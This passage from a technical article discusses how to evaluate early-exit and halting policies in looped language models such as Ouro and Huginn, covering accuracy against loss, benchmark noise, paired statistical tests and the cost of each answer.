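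The method's weakness is that it sets thresholds by token agreement. It assigns arithmetic a threshold of 0.30, but the same model had already lost five sixths of its correct answers at 0.7. Kaplan didn't test accuracy at 0.30, and there is little reason to expect it to be higher. For the other kinds of text, the study didn't measure whether the answers stayed as good. Kaplan reports that later tests on the same models and prompts did find losses in open-ended answers, and that these losses varied with the kind of text and couldn't be predicted from token agreement. An operator could still use the idea by choosing the threshold that preserves correct answers. Kaplan recommends testing every early-exit system on at least one set of questions with checkable answers.

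### Ouro at two or three iterations

Stopping looped models early seems to reduce their accuracy on some tasks less than their loss would suggest. Schwethelm and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with at least two iterations per token. It solved 78 percent of the problems at its full depth of four iterations, and they report that it performed well down to an average of about 2.5. At every average depth, letting each token stop separately gave higher accuracy than running all tokens to the same depth. In tests by Wu, Heo and Tan, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model needed an average of 3.55 iterations to maintain its BPB.

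The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different models and text and were judged by different standards. At 3.55 iterations, the larger model's loss was within 0.0005 BPB of its loss at full depth. GSM8K can't detect such a small change in quality, because with 1,319 test questions, an accuracy of 78 percent has a standard error of 1.1 points. At an average of 2.44 iterations, the larger model's loss was about 0.02 BPB above its loss at full depth, which might also count as performing well.

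The contrast is sharper at a uniform depth of two. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites results in which Ouro, when it wrote out its reasoning, solved about 43 percent of GSM8K problems with one iteration and 75 to 77 percent with two, three or four. Stopping every token at two iterations therefore lowered accuracy by at most about two points. On general text, the same change raised the larger Ouro model's loss by 0.51 BPB, which would make a depth of two look unusable. If two iterations are nearly enough for GSM8K, a rule that chooses each token's depth has little left to gain there.

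Other tasks benefit more from the last two iterations. Going from two iterations to four raised accuracy from 60.4 to 67.5 percent on MMLU's exam questions and from 71.2 to 74.3 percent on HellaSwag.

Accuracy can also require more depth than the loss suggests. The Ouro models tuned for reasoning usually predict their prompts best after one or two iterations. But on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, the larger model scored 19.0 with one iteration and 68.6 with two, according to figures quoted in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). Predicting a prompt is a different task from writing a solution, so the loss on prompts is a poor guide to how much depth the solution needs.

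### Simple stopping rules against Ouro's halting head

Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's trained halting head with simple rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The rules ended computation when the model was confident enough or when its state or prediction had nearly stopped changing. Each rule chose one depth for a whole question rather than for each token. The table shows the best simple rule for each model and benchmark, chosen on separate data.

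| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, head | Iterations, head | Accuracy, simple rule | Iterations, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | MMLU | 67.6% | 3.75 | 67.3% | 3.86 |
| 1.4B | ARC-Easy | 82.9% | 2.72 | 83.2% | 2.69 |
| 1.4B | ARC-Challenge | 59.8% | 2.65 | 59.5% | 3.12 |
| 1.4B | OpenBookQA | 42.8% | 3.13 | 41.6% | 2.95 |
| 1.4B | HellaSwag | 72.8% | 3.94 | 72.9% | 3.13 |
| 1.4B | CommonsenseQA | 74.7% | 3.43 | 74.9% | 3.93 |
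| 2.6B | MMLU | 74.4% | 3.33 | 74.7% | 3.30 |
| 2.6B | ARC-Easy | 87.2% | 3.68 | 87.2% | 3.92 |
| 2.6B | ARC-Challenge | 66.6% | 3.38 | 65.8% | 2.90 |
| 2.6B | OpenBookQA | 43.4% | 3.78 | 41.6% | 2.63 |
| 2.6B | HellaSwag | 77.5% | 2.93 | 77.6% | 3.69 |
| 2.6B | CommonsenseQA | 81.1% | 2.49 | 80.5% | 2.37 |

The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. Where it was more accurate, it led by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, based on single runs. The head's largest lead, 1.8 points on OpenBookQA, amounts to nine of the benchmark's 500 questions. These results give no clear reason to prefer either method, but they suggest that much of the information the head uses is already available in the model's predictions and states.

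Popescu and colleagues also give running times for the smaller model on a consumer graphics card. The speedups are relative to running all four iterations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full depth | Accuracy, head | Speedup, head | Accuracy, simple rule | Speedup, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 43.0% | 42.0% | 1.43× | 39.4% | 1.99× |
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 82.4% | 1.58× | 82.8% | 1.34× |
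| ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 59.5% | 1.51× | 59.7% | 1.40× |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.6% | 75.1% | 1.24× | 75.4% | 1.21× |

Every speedup equals four divided by the average number of iterations, to within rounding. Popescu and colleagues sometimes describe these times as estimates, and the match suggests that the times provide little information beyond the iteration counts. They probably don't include the time needed to run the stopping rules themselves.

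### Why benchmark scores may not separate models

Task accuracy is closer than loss to what users want, but it is much noisier. Wu, Heo and Tan scored their models on 46 tasks and rescaled each score so that random guessing gives 0. They concluded that the average score couldn't distinguish the models, and relied on bits per byte (BPB) instead.

The table compares their halting models trained with the mixture loss against the baseline without a halting head. Both ran all eight iterations. The spread is the expected standard deviation of the difference between one training run of each model, calculated from the published variation between seeds.

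| Parameters | Lead in BPB | Spread | Lead in task score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 0.0141 | 0.0027 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |
| 370 million | 0.0066 | 0.0003 | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |
| 770 million | 0.0067 | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 0.0033 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0049 | 0.0020 | 0.0059 | 0.0079 |

The lead in BPB is 2.5 to 21 times the spread, while the lead in task score is never even twice the spread. One reason is that a benchmark records only whether each answer is right. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of

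√(p · (1 − p) / n)

which is 1.6 points for 1,000 questions at 50 percent accuracy. BPB uses far more tokens and changes with every small change in probability, even if the model's choice stays the same. These models were also small, with average scores between 0.06 and 0.12 on Common Corpus, so many of their right answers were probably guesses. More questions would reduce this error, but they wouldn't remove the differences between training runs.

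The task scores did contain some information. Across four model sizes and two training datasets, the halting model had the higher task score in seven of eight comparisons and the lower bits per byte (BPB) in all eight.

*Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit in its comparison of training schedules for billion-parameter looped models. The losses were within 0.8 percent of each other, and task results differed no more between schedules than between seeds.

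Model rankings can differ even between similar benchmarks. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya et al., 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter looped model, running one iteration, with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The looped model was 5.3 points worse on GSM8K but 5.2 points better on MATH-500, another set of math problems. Over ten tasks, it was only half a point behind.

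The choice of benchmarks can favor one way of spending computation over another. In *Closing the Loop*, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters scored about the same on mathematics as an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters that used the same amount of computation. It trailed mainly on knowledge and common sense, by 1 to 9 points. One explanation is that the larger model's extra parameters store more facts.

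### Comparing policies fairly

Stopping thresholds, like any other part of a policy, should be chosen on data separate from the data used to report results. For the two benchmarks without public test answers, Popescu and colleagues chose thresholds on 20 percent of the available questions and reported results on the other 80 percent.

A single threshold gives only one combination of quality and compute. With the larger Ouro model on HellaSwag, the simple rule was 0.1 points more accurate than the head but used 3.69 iterations instead of 2.93, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. Varying the threshold traces a curve of accuracy against compute, and one policy is clearly better if its curve is higher throughout. The plot should also include uniform depth.

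The two policies should also store keys and values in the same way. When Schwethelm and colleagues ran Huginn for nine iterations, it solved 12.4 percent of GSM8K problems with separate keys and values for each iteration and 25.3 percent with one shared set. At 16 iterations, the scores were almost equal, at 30.9 and 32.5 percent. The number of iterations Huginn appears to need therefore depends partly on how the system stores keys and values.

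Evaluations should also have the model write its own answers, because an early error then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. When researchers score existing text, each prediction starts from a correct context. Kaplan tested this with a 24-layer model that predicted every token from layer 12. Its text had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 at full depth, and typically stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Training the decoding matrix on the model's own faulty output lowered the perplexity to 16, but the text still stayed coherent for only about nine tokens.

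Running all layers on occasional tokens helped, especially when the model's confidence determined which tokens. At half the full compute, running all layers at fixed intervals gave a perplexity of 14.4, while running them only when confidence was low gave 3.2. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested early exit in Huginn by having the model write answers to all 1,319 GSM8K questions. Accuracy collapsed when tokens stopped after only a few iterations, because the token being processed itself required the later iterations.

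When two policies answer the same questions, a paired test can detect much smaller differences than a comparison of two averages. Suppose their accuracies on GSM8K are 78 and 76 percent. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. But both policies will give the same result on most questions. If only the first policy solves b questions and only the second solves c, the test uses

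z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With b = 46 and c = 20, the gap is still two points, but z is 3.2. A value that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* uses this kind of paired test.

A paired test can still be inconclusive if it uses too few questions. On 200 GSM8K problems that Ouro answered without writing out its reasoning, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found a gain of 3.0 points from two to four iterations, with a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to +7.5. A paired test also doesn't measure variation between training runs. That variation doesn't matter when comparing two stopping rules on the same trained model, but comparing separately trained models requires several seeds for each.

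Finally, the cost should cover the whole answer:

cost per answer = cost of reading the prompt + tokens written × average cost per token

A shallower model can use less compute per token but write more tokens. Ladhak and colleagues measured this with Koi-4B, an Nvidia model that can run one to four iterations per token, using the same number for every token. The score is their estimate of the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The other columns are relative to one iteration and exclude the time spent processing the prompt.

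| Iterations | Score | Tokens per answer | Time per token | Writing time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.67 | 2.06 | about 1.4 |

Running one iteration instead of two saves 26 percent of the time per token but only about 6 percent of the writing time per answer, and the score falls by eight points. An exit rule that makes a model less accurate at each step could also save less time per answer than per token if the model then writes longer solutions. Counting only iterations per token would not show this difference.

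Limits on answer length can also affect the comparison. When Koi-4B kept only the last iteration's keys and values, it generated fewer tokens on nine of ten benchmarks, largely because fewer answers reached the limit. Researchers should report the limit and how many answers reach it under each policy.
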